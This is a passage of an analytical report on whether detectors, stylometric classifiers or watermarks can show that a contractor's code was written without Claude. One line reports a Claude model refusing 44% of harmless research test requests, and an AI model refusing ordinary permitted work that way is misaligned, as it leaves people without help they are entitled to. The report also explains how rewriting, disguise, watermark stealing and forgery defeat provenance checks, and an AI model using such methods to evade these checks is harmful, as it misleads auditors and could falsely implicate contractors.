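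A detector that is right about most functions can still be useless for certifying a codebase, because a certificate covers every function at once. Suppose people wrote all 10,000 functions in a product, and a detector has a false positive rate of 1%, far better than the 24% in Chauhan and Nur's test. It will flag about 100 functions. If *f* is the false positive rate, *n* the number of functions and the errors are independent of each other, the chance that it flags none is

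(1 − *f*)^*n* ≈ *e*^(−*fn*).

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written functions and its errors are independent, a clean codebase of 10,000 functions has about a 10^−44 chance of passing, so in practice an honest contractor would never pass. For a clean codebase of this size to pass about 90% of the time, the detector could wrongly flag only one function in 100,000. The median codebase in Black Duck's audits has about twice as many files as this example has functions. If the detector judged each file separately, it could wrongly flag only about one file in 206,000 to give that codebase the same 90% chance.

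The table applies several measured rates to the same 10,000 human-written functions. The last column gives the share of machine-written code that the detector caught at the same setting.

| Detector and data | False positive rate | Expected false flags | Chance of no false flag | Machine-written code caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and Nur, unfamiliar code | 24% | 2,400 | Practically zero | 94% |
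| Berdichevsky and colleagues, trained model, familiar code | 0.42% | 42 | Below 10^−18 | 99% |
| Berdichevsky and colleagues, untrained model, familiar code | 0.38% | 38 | Below 10^−16 | 3.5% |
| Yotkova and colleagues, one simple rule, training data | 0.1% | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 | 10% |
| Rate needed for a 90% chance of passing | 0.001% | 0.1 | 90% | Not measured |

The second row shows that a detector can catch most machine-written code while rarely flagging human code, but only on code like its training data. The third row is from a general model that was not trained for this task and labeled nearly everything human-written. The fourth row is the closest to a strict setting. Yotkova and colleagues measured how much of each sample looked like ordinary language and flagged the sample if that share exceeded 30%. They chose that cutoff to protect human authors, and the rule missed about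 nine in ten machine-written samples.

Nobody appears to have measured how much machine-written code a detector still catches when it wrongly flags only one human-written sample in 100,000. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below that level, a tester needs about 300,000 human-written samples with no false flags. The competition's validation set had 47,695. Its final test set may be large enough, but the organisers had not released the correct answers when Skurla and colleagues wrote their paper. Any result would apply only to code like the test data.

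The assumption of independent errors makes the chance of passing look too low. Functions in one codebase resemble each other because the same people wrote them under the same style rules, so a detector that wrongly flags one will often flag its neighbours. If the 10,000 functions fall into 100 groups of 100, and the detector always treats a whole group alike, then with a false positive rate of 1% the chance of no flag rises from practically zero to 37%. The expected number of false flags is still 100, but they now occur in groups of 100. An innocent team with an unusual style would then appear to have written a whole module with AI.

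### What detectors are good for

A detector can help a reviewer decide where to look first. Suppose models wrote 100 of a codebase's 10,000 functions, and the reviewer applies a rule as strict as that of Yotkova and colleagues. If that rule's error rates held for this codebase, it would flag about 20 functions, half of them correctly. The reviewer could manageably ask the programmers about 20 functions, and the answers might reveal a habit that affects many more. The result would be a poor basis for punishing anyone, since half of the flagged functions would be human-written. Chauhan and Nur say that a person must review their detector's results before any consequential decision.

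Detectors can also estimate how much code in a large collection came from machines, without a correct verdict on each file. Let *q* be the share of files that a detector flags, *t* the share of machine-written files it catches and *f* its false positive rate. The share of machine-written files is then

(*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

If a detector with Chauhan and Nur's error rates flagged 45% of a large collection, the estimated share of AI-written code would be about 30%. Random errors largely cancel out over many files, which is why researchers can use detectors to estimate AI's share of the code on GitHub. But errors in the assumed rates bias the estimate no matter how many files there are. If the false positive rate on that collection were 14% instead of 24%, the correct estimate would be about 39%.

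If a detector estimated that the share of AI-written code in one contractor's work was near zero, that would be some evidence that its developers rarely deliver unedited AI-written code. A model could still have written a few functions, and if Claude had written even one of them for the contract, a certificate that nobody used Claude would be false. A "human" verdict also would not rule out uses of Claude that leave no machine-written lines in the product.

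Most contractors' codebases would not pass as entirely human-written. The defence rules let contractors use other companies' models, and most professional developers now use coding agents. Even a perfect detector would therefore flag much of their code as AI-written, and that result would not show whether the model was Claude.

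## Can the code itself show which model wrote it?

Contractors may use other companies' models, so a certificate about Claude depends on identifying which model wrote the code. The usual method is code stylometry, which measures programming style. The best classifiers are right about 95% of the time when choosing among five models they were trained to recognize. They score much lower on broader tests that include code written by humans and by models missing from the training data.

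### Measuring style

Researchers first used code stylometry to identify human programmers, for instance in disputes over who owned a program or in tracing malware. *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms* (Yemets and Horváth, 2026) describes an early study in which Krsul and Spafford used more than fifty measurements of layout, style and structure to identify 29 programmers with about 73% accuracy. In 2015 Caliskan-Islam and colleagues identified 1,600 contestants in Google Code Jam, a programming competition, with about 94% accuracy.

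Researchers now use many of the same measurements to tell models apart. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) lists the main ones, including naming habits (`total_count` or `totalCount`), layout (tabs or spaces, and where the braces go), the number and placement of comments, and the choice of libraries. Other measurements come from the syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program nest, such as a `return` inside an `if` inside a loop. Counting how often each kind of part sits inside another gives a profile that barely changes when someone renames the variables or changes the layout.

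A classifier learns from examples whose authors are known. XGBoost, a standard program for this, builds hundreds of small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements (say, whether more than a tenth of the lines are comments), and adds up their results. Newer classifiers adapt a language model that reads the code directly, as many detectors do. The last step gives each candidate *k* a score *z*ₖ and turns the scores into probabilities:

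*P*(*k*) = *e*^(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*z*ⱼ)

Three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The listed candidates' probabilities always add up to 100%, so the classifier picks one of them even if the real author isn't on the list.

### High scores in C and JavaScript

Bisztray and colleagues wrote 300 task templates with blanks to fill in, such as one for a bubble sort of an array whose size can be anything from 1 to 100. They produced 4,000 tasks from these templates and gave each task to eight models. After removing exact duplicates and code that would not compile, they had 32,000 C programs. They trained classifiers on 80% of the programs and tested them on the rest.

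Their best classifier distinguished GPT-4.1 from its close relative GPT-4o with 97.56% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Among five models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3), it was right 95.40% of the time, against 20% for guessing. XGBoost reached 90.8% after less than a minute of training. Models could differ even on a program that prints a single line of text, to which GPT-4o added two comments and GPT-4.1 added none.

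Some of the same researchers then tested more models in a different language. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) had 20 models each do 250 server-software tasks, such as building a service that shortens web addresses. Each model did every task ten times, producing 50,000 programs in total. Accuracy in identifying the model was 95.8% among five OpenAI models, 94.6% among ten models and 88.5% among all twenty. The detailed results give slightly lower figures for ten and twenty models, 93.6% and 86.0%, possibly because of a faster training method that, according to the paper, lowers accuracy by 1–3%.

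*Code Fingerprints* (2026) reports a similar result for four models and four programming languages. It separates features of the code that the task dictates from those peculiar to the model, and finds consistent differences between the models.

Comments carry a good deal of this signal, but a trained classifier can evidently find patterns elsewhere in the code too. When Bisztray and colleagues removed the comments, one classifier's accuracy on the five-model test fell from 92.65% to 85.45%.

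Models are poor at recognising their own code. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, asked current commercial models whether they had written a given solution. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on their own code and on other code, was between 49% and 58%, and guessing would give 50%. When the models had to pick their own code from two solutions, they did best when the other model's code was shorter, which suggests that many were picking the longer solution. So a contractor can't settle the matter by asking Claude whether it wrote the code. But a classifier trained to identify which model wrote a piece of code could still separate most pairs of models after Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments, type hints and local names.

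### Were the test tasks new?

The C result has a design weakness. The 4,000 tasks came from 300 templates, so each model answered each template about 13 times, with different details filled in. Bisztray and colleagues describe an 80/20 split between training and test data but mention no rule for keeping versions of the same template together. If they split the programs at random, the chance that all 12 or so other versions of a test program also landed in the test set is about 0.2^12, or four in a billion. Practically every test program would therefore have had other versions in the training data, written by the same model for nearly the same task.

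This makes classification easier, although the task alone doesn't identify the model, because all eight models did the same tasks. A classifier can memorise how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a bubble sort without learning anything about how that model writes a parser. The 95.40% therefore measures how well the classifier recognises models on familiar tasks, but a contractor's codebase consists mostly of unfamiliar ones.

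The JavaScript study has the same weakness, since each model did every task ten times. Tihanyi and colleagues measured the overlap in wording between programs on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was about 0.25 for programs by the same model and 0.04 for programs by different models. They reasonably take this as a sign of a model's fingerprint, but it also means that a model's earlier answers to a task would greatly help a classifier recognise the next one.

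Both teams tested their classifiers on some new tasks. Bisztray and colleagues report that theirs attributed code from new templates to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with 99% and 100% confidence, but they don't say how many programs they tried, and confidence doesn't measure accuracy. The JavaScript check is more convincing. Accuracy fell by only 1–2% on 500 programs for tasks absent from the training data, so memorised tasks can't explain most of that result, at least for OpenAI's models writing server software. Neither study reports a comparable check for Claude.

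### Ten model families and human code

In Subtask B of the SemEval competition, a harder test, teams had to say whether a person or one of ten model families wrote each sample. The families included those of OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, but not Claude. According to Skurla and colleagues, some models in the test were missing from the training data, though they belonged to the ten families.

Chauhan and Nur trained a classifier in the ordinary way and got 88.4% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.086, because it had learned to answer "human" and little else. People wrote 442,000 of the 500,000 training samples, while each of the ten model families contributed between about 2,000 and 10,000. A program that always answers "human" is therefore right for 88.4% of samples. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.884 × 1 / (0.884 + 1), or 0.94, for the human class and zero for each model family. The average over all eleven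 classes is 0.085, almost exactly the classifier's score.

Chauhan and Nur then changed the training to penalize mistakes on a class more heavily the rarer the class was. Macro F1 rose to 0.345 on the validation data, while accuracy fell to 78.7%. The lost accuracy has to come from human-written code. Chauhan and Nur interpret it as machine-written samples that the classifier now attributes correctly, but correct attributions would have raised accuracy. Since 88.4% of samples were human-written and only 78.7% of all answers were right, the classifier must have attributed at least 11% of the human code to a model, and an honest contractor would have trouble explaining that many false attributions.

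Other teams did somewhat better. Ispas and Nisioi came seventh of 34 with 0.422, and Skurla and colleagues came thirteenth with 0.396, a result they describe as significantly behind the top systems. Kupfer and colleagues, who came fifth, found that a strong general-purpose language model did better than models pre-trained on code.

*AICD Bench*, the larger benchmark by Orel and colleagues, reports similar results for eleven model families. Their best classifier had a macro F1 of 0.328. The average across all the classifiers they tried was 0.149 for models in the training data and 0.046 for new models from the same families. Random guessing scored 0.057 on the task as a whole.

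| Test | Possible answers | Score | Human code in the test? | Models missing from training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, Bisztray and colleagues | 5 models | 95.4% accuracy | No | No |
| JavaScript, Tihanyi and colleagues | 20 models | 86.0–88.5% accuracy | No | No |
| SemEval Subtask B, Ispas and Nisioi | 10 families or human | 0.422 macro F1 | Yes | Yes |
| *AICD Bench*, best classifier | 11 families or human | 0.328 macro F1 | Yes | Yes |

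The table exaggerates the gap a little because accuracy and macro F1 are different measures. The tasks also differ, since a family can include large and small models from several years, and these may have less style in common than repeated answers from one model. OpenAI's family in *AICD Bench* is an exception because it contains only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The best classifier recognised 80.7% of its samples.

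### Why models resemble each other

Chauhan and Nur suggest three reasons why code from different models looks alike: the models are trained on much the same public code, they have similar designs, and a competition problem has a limited number of sensible solutions. The errors in *AICD Bench* fit these hypotheses fairly well. The best classifier attributed more than half of the samples from Google's Gemini models to Gemma, another Google family. It also labelled 47.6% of StarCoder's code as human. StarCoder was trained mostly on human-written open source code.

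DeepSeek's models are hard to identify in all of these tests. The best classifier in *AICD Bench* recognised 7% of their samples. In SemEval, none of the four classifiers that Ispas and Nisioi trained had an F1 score above 0.11 for the DeepSeek class, although that class had more training samples than some that were easier to identify. Even in the favourable C test, DeepSeek-V3 had the most errors. Of its 800 programs, 723 were attributed correctly, and most of the rest were attributed to Llama, Claude or GPT-4.1.

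Training on another model's output could make the resemblance stronger. If model Y learned from a large amount of model X's code and picked up its habits, a classifier might attribute Y's code to X. A contractor that had used only Y would then appear to have broken a ban on X. The classifier would have detected a real link between the models, but that link matters only for the broadest of the six meanings of "without model X". Tihanyi and colleagues add that models could converge on one style as more of their training data comes from other models, which would make attribution harder.

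### From contests to classrooms

Research on human authors gives another reason to doubt that high scores will carry over to ordinary software. Yemets and Horváth trained the same kind of classifier on contest code and on university coursework, and always tested it on tasks absent from its training data. On contest code, it identified the right programmer 92.6% of the time among 10 programmers and 70.7% among 1,000. On coursework, it was right 0.2% of the time among 690 students who had done fixed assignments (guessing would give 0.14%) and 0.06% among 812 students with open-ended projects (guessing would give 0.12%).

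Part of the difference comes from the amount of code per person. The 1,000 contest programmers were the most active, and accuracy on contest code fell to between 11% and 28% with only ten solutions from each. Yemets and Horváth also point to the students' short programs, shared templates and unsettled habits. A different classifier, which learned from individual characters, had some success with the students, correctly identifying 17.6% of them when there were only 100 to choose from.

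Researchers can generate as many training samples as they want from a language model, which they can't do with a first-year student, and the model's habits are probably steadier. But company code has some of the features that made coursework hard to attribute, such as shared templates, a common style guide and many small changes to existing files. None of the studies of AI models tested attribution on a company's codebase, so their accuracy there is unknown.

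### What a certificate would need

Code in a codebase could come from any model or person, but the C and JavaScript studies tested their classifiers only on code from models they were trained to recognize. Neither study included human-written code, and both teams name unseen models as a subject for future work. The C classifier would attribute a function that a person wrote in 1998 to one of its five models.

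An auditor could discard the classifier's answers unless their confidence scores are very high. Yemets and Horváth describe a test of this approach on human authors. On contest code, where the classifier was already good, the remaining answers were almost all correct. On the fixed assignments, accuracy stayed too low to be useful even for the most confident answers.

New models are a smaller obstacle when the banned model is known and available. The 32,000 programs in the C study cost about $350 to generate, and about 2,000 per model would have been enough for similar accuracy. The study's only Claude model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, but an auditor could cheaply collect samples from each new version of Claude and retrain the classifier. Retraining wouldn't help with versions that Anthropic has withdrawn, or with private models from other companies that the classifier might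 confuse with Claude.

Even a very accurate classifier would lead to false accusations against contractors that used only permitted models. In the five-model C test, the classifier attributed 184 of the 4,000 test programs (4.6%) to the wrong model. If those errors were spread evenly across the five models, each was wrongly credited with about 37 of the 3,200 programs that the other four wrote, a false positive rate of about 1.15%. At that rate, if a contractor had 10,000 functions, all written by permitted models, the classifier would attribute about 115 of them to Claude. The test conditions were favourable, with whole programs, familiar tasks and every possible author on the list.

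A classifier can also miss code that a model did write, especially in short edits. Yemets and Horváth cite work by Dauber and colleagues showing that small fragments are much harder to attribute than whole programs, although accuracy recovers when several fragments are known to come from the same account. An auditor who has only the finished code doesn't know which fragments share an account. *AICD Bench* leaves out samples of fewer than six lines, so it doesn't measure how often a classifier would catch a one-line repair by Claude. In the earlier sensor-reading example, the one line left from model X only named the function and its input, and many models and people would have written the same line.

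### Edited and rewritten code

A classifier's accuracy on rewritten code depends on who rewrote it and whether the classifier was trained on that kind of rewriting. Tihanyi and colleagues ran their JavaScript programs through a standard tool that shrinks code, partly by shortening names. The classifier's accuracy at identifying which of twenty models wrote a program fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%. They conclude that the classifier relies more on a program's structure and how values pass through it than on names and layout.

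That is good evidence that stylometry can still work after routine automatic processing. But Tihanyi and colleagues list separate training times for each version of the code, so they appear to have trained a new classifier on the altered programs. An auditor may not know which tools have processed a contractor's code, and a classifier trained on unaltered code might do worse on it.

Rewriting by another model seems to do more damage. Bisztray and colleagues cite a test on the CodeMirage benchmark in which F1 for telling machine-written from human-written code fell from 0.95 to 0.65 after a different model paraphrased the samples. The scores above 0.80 that Orel and colleagues report for the same benchmark also cover paraphrased code, so the size of the drop may depend on the detector. Both results measure only whether machine involvement can be detected. Attributing paraphrased code to a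 particular model would be harder even to define, because two models may have contributed to it.

Deliberate disguise is a bigger problem still. Bisztray and colleagues cite earlier work on human programmers in which edits designed to mislead two leading classifiers succeeded in 99% of attempts. They did not test their own classifier against deliberate changes of style, and Tihanyi and colleagues also leave such attacks for later work. An auditor most needs a reliable result when a contractor wants to hide its use of Claude, but a clean result would be least reliable then because that contractor has a motive to disguise its code.

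None of these studies measured the most ordinary kind of rewriting, in which a programmer keeps changing a model's draft over months of maintenance. The resulting file may contain work by several people and models, so a classifier that attributes the whole file to one of them would leave out the rest.

### Testing for a single model

A certificate about Claude requires only a yes or no for one model, not a name for every author. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) tests a similar question. Its method estimates how likely it is that a set of code samples came from a suspect model, and it needs no training on labelled examples. In tests on models such as DeepSeek-Coder, CodeGemma and Stable-Code, with about 2,000 samples, the method ranked a random matching case, where the samples did come from the suspect model, above a random non-matching one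 at least 90% of the time.

The method needs many samples, which is a problem for showing that a model wrote none of the code. It tests a collection as a whole, so if Claude wrote 20 functions out of 10,000, the collection would look like the work of whoever wrote the other 9,980. Splitting the codebase into smaller groups would leave too few samples in each.

The method also needs the probability that the suspect model assigns to each sample. Canonne and colleagues call this a common form of access, but the maker of a closed model decides whether to offer it. An auditor would need Anthropic's help to test a codebase for Claude this way.

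## Would watermarks in generated code settle the question?

Stylometry depends on patterns that a model happens to produce. A watermark is a pattern that the model's maker adds on purpose and can detect later with a secret key. In principle, this removes two obstacles to identifying Claude's code. Each company has its own key, so a match points to one company's models. The maker can also calculate the false positive rate in advance, without measuring it on samples of human-written code.

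### Counting green tokens

Many watermarks build on the one in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023). Before the model writes each token, a program combines the few preceding tokens with the secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into "green" tokens and all the others. The program then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, δ. This makes green tokens more likely, but the model can still pick another token if its score is high enough. The split changes with the preceding tokens, so readers see no pattern.

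Checking a text doesn't require the model. As *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, a checker recomputes the split at each position, counts the green tokens and calculates

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

*g* is the number of green tokens out of *T*, and *γ* is the share expected to be green by chance. *z* is the number of standard deviations by which *g* exceeds the count expected by chance. If *γ* is 0.5 and 140 of 200 tokens are green, *z* is 40 / 7.07, or 5.7. An unmarked text would score that high roughly once in 100 million times.

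Code often leaves the model little choice of token, so it favors green tokens less. If only 55% of the 200 tokens are green, *z* is 1.4, a score that about one in 13 unmarked texts would reach. At 55% green, *z* equals 0.1 × √*T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so the checker needs 1,600 tokens to reach a *z* of 4.

Testing a whole codebase at once doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Claude wrote 20 of a product's 10,000 functions, each function has 100 tokens, and 70% of Claude's tokens are green. Those 20 functions contain 400 more green tokens than chance would produce. But the standard deviation of the green count across all million tokens is 500, so *z* is only 0.8.

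The checker must therefore test each function separately. To keep to the earlier limit of one wrong flag per 100,000 human-written functions, it can flag only functions with a *z* of about 4.3 or more. A function that is 70% green needs about 114 tokens to reach that score, and one that is 55% green needs about 1,800. The sensor-reading function in the earlier example has fewer than 100 tokens, which is too few at either percentage.

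The calculation also assumes that each token is independent evidence. But programmers repeat phrases, and a phrase repeated in the same context always gets the same colours, so a careful checker counts it only once. This leaves fewer tokens to test.

### Claude's watermark

Claude uses a different scheme. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The model still chooses at random among plausible words, but the key and the preceding words supply the randomness.

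SynthID-Text embeds a watermark by choosing each token through a tournament. In a simplified version, the model draws four candidates for the next token, say `total`, `total`, `sum` and `acc`. For each round, every token gets a value of 0 or 1, computed from the key and the preceding tokens. Candidates meet in pairs, the higher value wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The winner of the last round becomes the next token. A checker with the key can recompute the values, which average more than one half in marked text.

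If all four candidates are the same token, the tournament can't affect which token is picked, so it leaves no watermark. That is why Anthropic says code generally carries less of the watermark than other text. The watermark can still appear where the wording is arbitrary, and Anthropic gives comments as an example. But a watermark mostly in comments is as fragile as a detector that relies on them.

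### Watermarks designed for code

One way to adapt a watermark to code is to mark only the tokens where the model had several plausible options. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) introduced SWEET, which uses entropy to identify these tokens. Entropy is zero bits when only one token is possible and one bit when there are two equally likely options. SWEET marks the tokens whose entropy exceeds a threshold and computes *z* from those tokens alone.

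Suppose only 50 of 200 tokens offered a real choice, and 35 of those are green, while 75 of the other 150 are green by chance. Counting all 200 tokens gives 110 green and a *z* of 1.4. Counting only the 50 gives (35 − 25) / 3.54, or 2.8. At these rates, SWEET would reach a *z* of 4 with 400 tokens of code, while counting every token would take 1,600. But SWEET requires the checker to run a language model over the code to estimate which tokens offered a real choice.

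Marking fewer tokens also reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the risk of breaking the program. Suppose the right operator is `<=`, and the model gives it a probability of 80% and `<` 20%. If only `<` is green and δ is 2, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues call a moderate bias, the chance of the wrong operator rises to 65%. If the probabilities are instead 99.9% and 0.1%, the chance of the wrong operator rises only to 0.7%. High entropy can mean that two tokens are equally good, but it can also mean that only one is right and the model gives the wrong one a substantial probability.

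Claude's method should do less harm because the candidates come from the model's own probabilities. Anthropic reports no effect on content, creativity or readability in its internal tests. It also cites Google DeepMind's finding that users rated marked and unmarked Gemini answers about equally. Neither result measures how often watermarking breaks code. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites other studies in which watermarks made models less useful for later tasks or worse at following instructions.

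Other schemes put the mark in how the program is written. `count += 1` and `count = count + 1` do the same thing, so the choice between them can store one bit, as can the choice between two variable names. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) spreads its mark across names, operators and structure. Such a mark can't break the program if the alternatives are equivalent. It can also store several bits, enough in principle to identify a version of a model.

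### What editing does to the mark

Ordinary editing damages some of these watermarks. Deleting a program's comments does not change how it behaves, but *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) reports that doing so sharply lowers the detection rates of SWEET and EWD, another leading scheme for code.

Renaming variables also weakens SWEET. *MATRIX* (2026) explains that a two-token name may become five tokens long, which misaligns the groups of tokens that the checker examines. An older scheme called ACW sorts variables by name, so renaming scrambles part of its mark. An automatic refactoring tool, which reorganises code without changing what it does, undoes several of ACW's other changes. *MATRIX* proposes a scheme that stores its mark redundantly in two channels, and reports that it withstands renaming and refactoring and remains detectable after a language model rewrites the code.

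*RoCoMark* (2026) tested its own scheme and three others on 974 short programming exercises, renaming a growing share of the variables. Its own scheme scored highest at every level of renaming. These papers generally find their own scheme the most robust, and they test on exercises much shorter than a product's codebase.

Rewriting by a language model is the hardest test, and the results depend heavily on which model does it. *SWaRL* (2026) had two small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, refactor marked programs. It measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a marked sample scores higher than an unmarked one. Guessing gives 0.5. On one set of exercises, its scheme scored 0.819 after one model's refactoring and 0.884 after the other's, the best results among the schemes it compared. But at 0.819, an unmarked sample outscores a marked one almost one time in five, and a certifier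 needs a rate of wrong flags closer to one in 100,000.

*RoCoMark* used five models as attackers and counted only the rewritten programs that still worked. Detection varied by attacker. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, the mark survived in 32.8% of files refactored by GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model much weaker than those a contractor can use in 2026. The paper attributes even that survival rate to incomplete refactoring, since the model often left some variable names unchanged.

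### Can any watermark survive a determined rewrite?

Theorists have proved results in both directions, under different assumptions. The impossibility result assumes that an attacker can check whether a text is still good and can make small random changes that often keep it good. It also assumes that enough of these changes can lead from any good text to practically any other. Without needing the key, the attacker makes a change, keeps it if the text is still good, and repeats until the text has almost no connection with the original and the watermark is gone.

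These assumptions suit code fairly well, since a test suite can check whether a program still works and another model can propose the changes. But tests miss faults, and some programs have few good alternatives.

The positive results prove that removing certain marks must reduce the quality of the text. They assume that the attacker can't produce equally good text independently, since such an attacker could ignore the watermarked model. In experiments with two small open models, the strongest attack brought detection down to 50% only by reducing the quality of the text to zero out of 100.

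A defence contractor doesn't fit that assumption, because it may use other companies' models that also write good code. It could have one of them rewrite every function Claude wrote. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the mark and says it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. But the contractor would still have used Claude on the contract.

Less thorough rewriting can leave enough marked text to detect. In tests on prose that people had heavily paraphrased, detecting a watermark took about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. A long module that someone has only partly rewritten might therefore still carry a detectable Claude watermark, if it had enough marked tokens to begin with.

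### Which companies mark code

Anthropic marks the output of its current models everywhere, including in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that models launched since 2 August 2026 carry the mark from the start and that the company has been adding it to older ones. Users cannot turn it off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

Watermark coverage still has gaps. Six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not mark their output reliably when a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only Claude model in Bisztray and colleagues' attribution test, isn't on Anthropic's list of marked models. Desyatirikov found that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 were still listed as unmarked on 23 September but were listed as marked by 8 November.

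Few people can run the check. Anthropic's detector for text is in private preview for groups such as regulators, law enforcement, journalists and independent researchers, and for selected companies that EU law requires to check their own Claude output. An American contractor checking a supplier's code doesn't obviously belong to any of these groups.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in October that it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, but only in the European Union. Customers who use its models through their own software can turn the mark on anywhere, but it is off by default. Bonk's headline, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (2026), includes code in the plan, but OpenAI has not published the criteria for eligible output. Only approved researchers and expert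 organisations can use its detector.

OpenAI reported that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector caught roughly four in five watermarked 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words, as is often the case in code. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

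Google already marks most of its AI-generated text with SynthID, according to Information Age, but that doesn't show how much of the mark ends up in the code its models write.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken watermarking. SynthID-Text and the green-list scheme add the mark in the program that picks the tokens, so a user who runs the model on their own computer can leave that step out. Researchers have also trained marks into the weights, but a contractor barred from using Claude could still rewrite Claude's code with an unmarked open model.

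Open models could also carry another model's watermark. Experiments with a watermark other than Claude's show that a model trained on marked text inherits a detectable trace. If Claude's watermark passes on in the same way, code from an open model trained on Claude's output could set off Anthropic's detector. A contractor that never used Claude could then come under suspicion, as can also happen with inherited style.

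### The EU's marking duty leaves out source code

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced these marks because of the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as synthetic. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains.

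The duty doesn't cover source code. In its guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) excludes anything written in a programming or configuration language for a computer to run, along with comments that form an integral part of it. It also excludes software libraries and very short outputs. The Commission reasons that the duty exists to protect people from deception, so it doesn't target content that people aren't meant to interpret or act on.

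Only the final version of the guidelines explicitly excludes source code, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out, but companies will probably treat them as the main interpretation of Article 50. A manual that Claude writes for a program is ordinary text and would normally need a mark.

The Act's code of practice is voluntary and sets out steps for meeting the Article 50 duties, which don't cover source code. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, have signed it. Code that Claude writes still carries some of the mark because Anthropic applies it at the level of the model, but the company could stop marking source code without breaking this part of the Act.

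The exclusion also affects access to detectors. The Commission says providers must make detection available to people who may encounter marked content, and must eventually rely on shared standards that let anyone run the check. Those rules could one day give everyone access to Claude's text detector, but they don't entitle an auditor to a detector that works well on code.

### False and forged marks

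A watermark can also appear in code that Claude didn't write. A programmer might write a module herself and then ask Claude to reword the comments. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. The programmer has broken a ban on any use of Claude, but she may not have broken one that covers only delivered lines of code.

Forgery is more serious. Someone who wanted to discredit a supplier could paste comments written by Claude into an open source package that the supplier uses. A more skilled attacker could try to "steal" the watermark without the key, by sending the model many requests, learning which words the watermark makes more likely in which contexts, and then writing text that passes the check. Desyatirikov notes that such an attacker would first want to know whether the model is watermarked at all, which proved hard to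 establish for Claude. Still, a contractor facing a penalty over a detected mark would have reason to ask for other evidence.

### When a missing mark would count

A missing watermark is evidence against Claude's use only if Claude would have left one. That requires four conditions, and current practice fully meets none of them.

| Condition | Practice for Claude in December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
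| Claude marks every output | Current models mark text, but predictable code carries little of the mark, and some older models may omit it under changed settings | Partly |
| It has always done so | Marking began in August 2026, and some models followed only in the autumn | No |
| The mark survives ordinary work | Light editing probably leaves some of it in prose, but deleting comments or rewriting code can remove it | Not reliably |
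| The verifier can run the check | The detector is in private preview | Only for selected groups |

The second gap matters a great deal now, though it will shrink as old code disappears from products. The ban dates from March, so contractors worked under it for about five months while Claude's output carried no mark. Anthropic warns that a missing mark doesn't show that Claude had no part in a text.

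OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much a verifier could learn from a clean check. The earlier formula started from a 47% chance that a US developer uses Claude Code. If a detector misses 20% of marked passages, a clean result on one passage lowers that chance to 15%. If editing raises the miss rate to 83%, a clean result lowers it only to 42%. These rates are for OpenAI's watermark on prose, so the rates for Claude's code may well be worse.

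A clean result on many passages would be stronger evidence against heavy use. If Claude wrote 50 separate passages and the detector had a 17% chance of finding each one, it would miss them all only about once in 11,000 cases. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would have a 40% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 50 human-written passages. It also couldn't reveal uses of Claude that left none of its words in the code, however many passages it checked.

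Verifiers would also have to trust Anthropic, which holds the key and runs the detector. That is awkward for the Department, which excluded Anthropic partly because the company might secretly alter its models. Anthropic could give the key to an independent body, but that body would still need to know which models used the key, and when.

To test from the outside whether Claude's output is watermarked, Desyatirikov had Claude copy a number into a sentence and then choose one of four words. A keyed watermark should make some numbers shift the choice in the same direction across different sentences. Ten versions of the test found no such effect in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, although the same method detected a watermark that Desyatirikov had added to a small open model.

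A redesigned test with 40-digit numbers found a shift on Fable but none on Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 5, which were unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some numbers than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. An unmarked open model could also produce a shift of the same size. When Anthropic later began marking the other two Claude models, one of them developed a similar shift, which makes a watermark the likelier explanation. A verifier who finds no mark must therefore rely on Anthropic's statement that the model was marking its output when the contractor's developers used it.

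## Do commit histories and company logs show which model was used?

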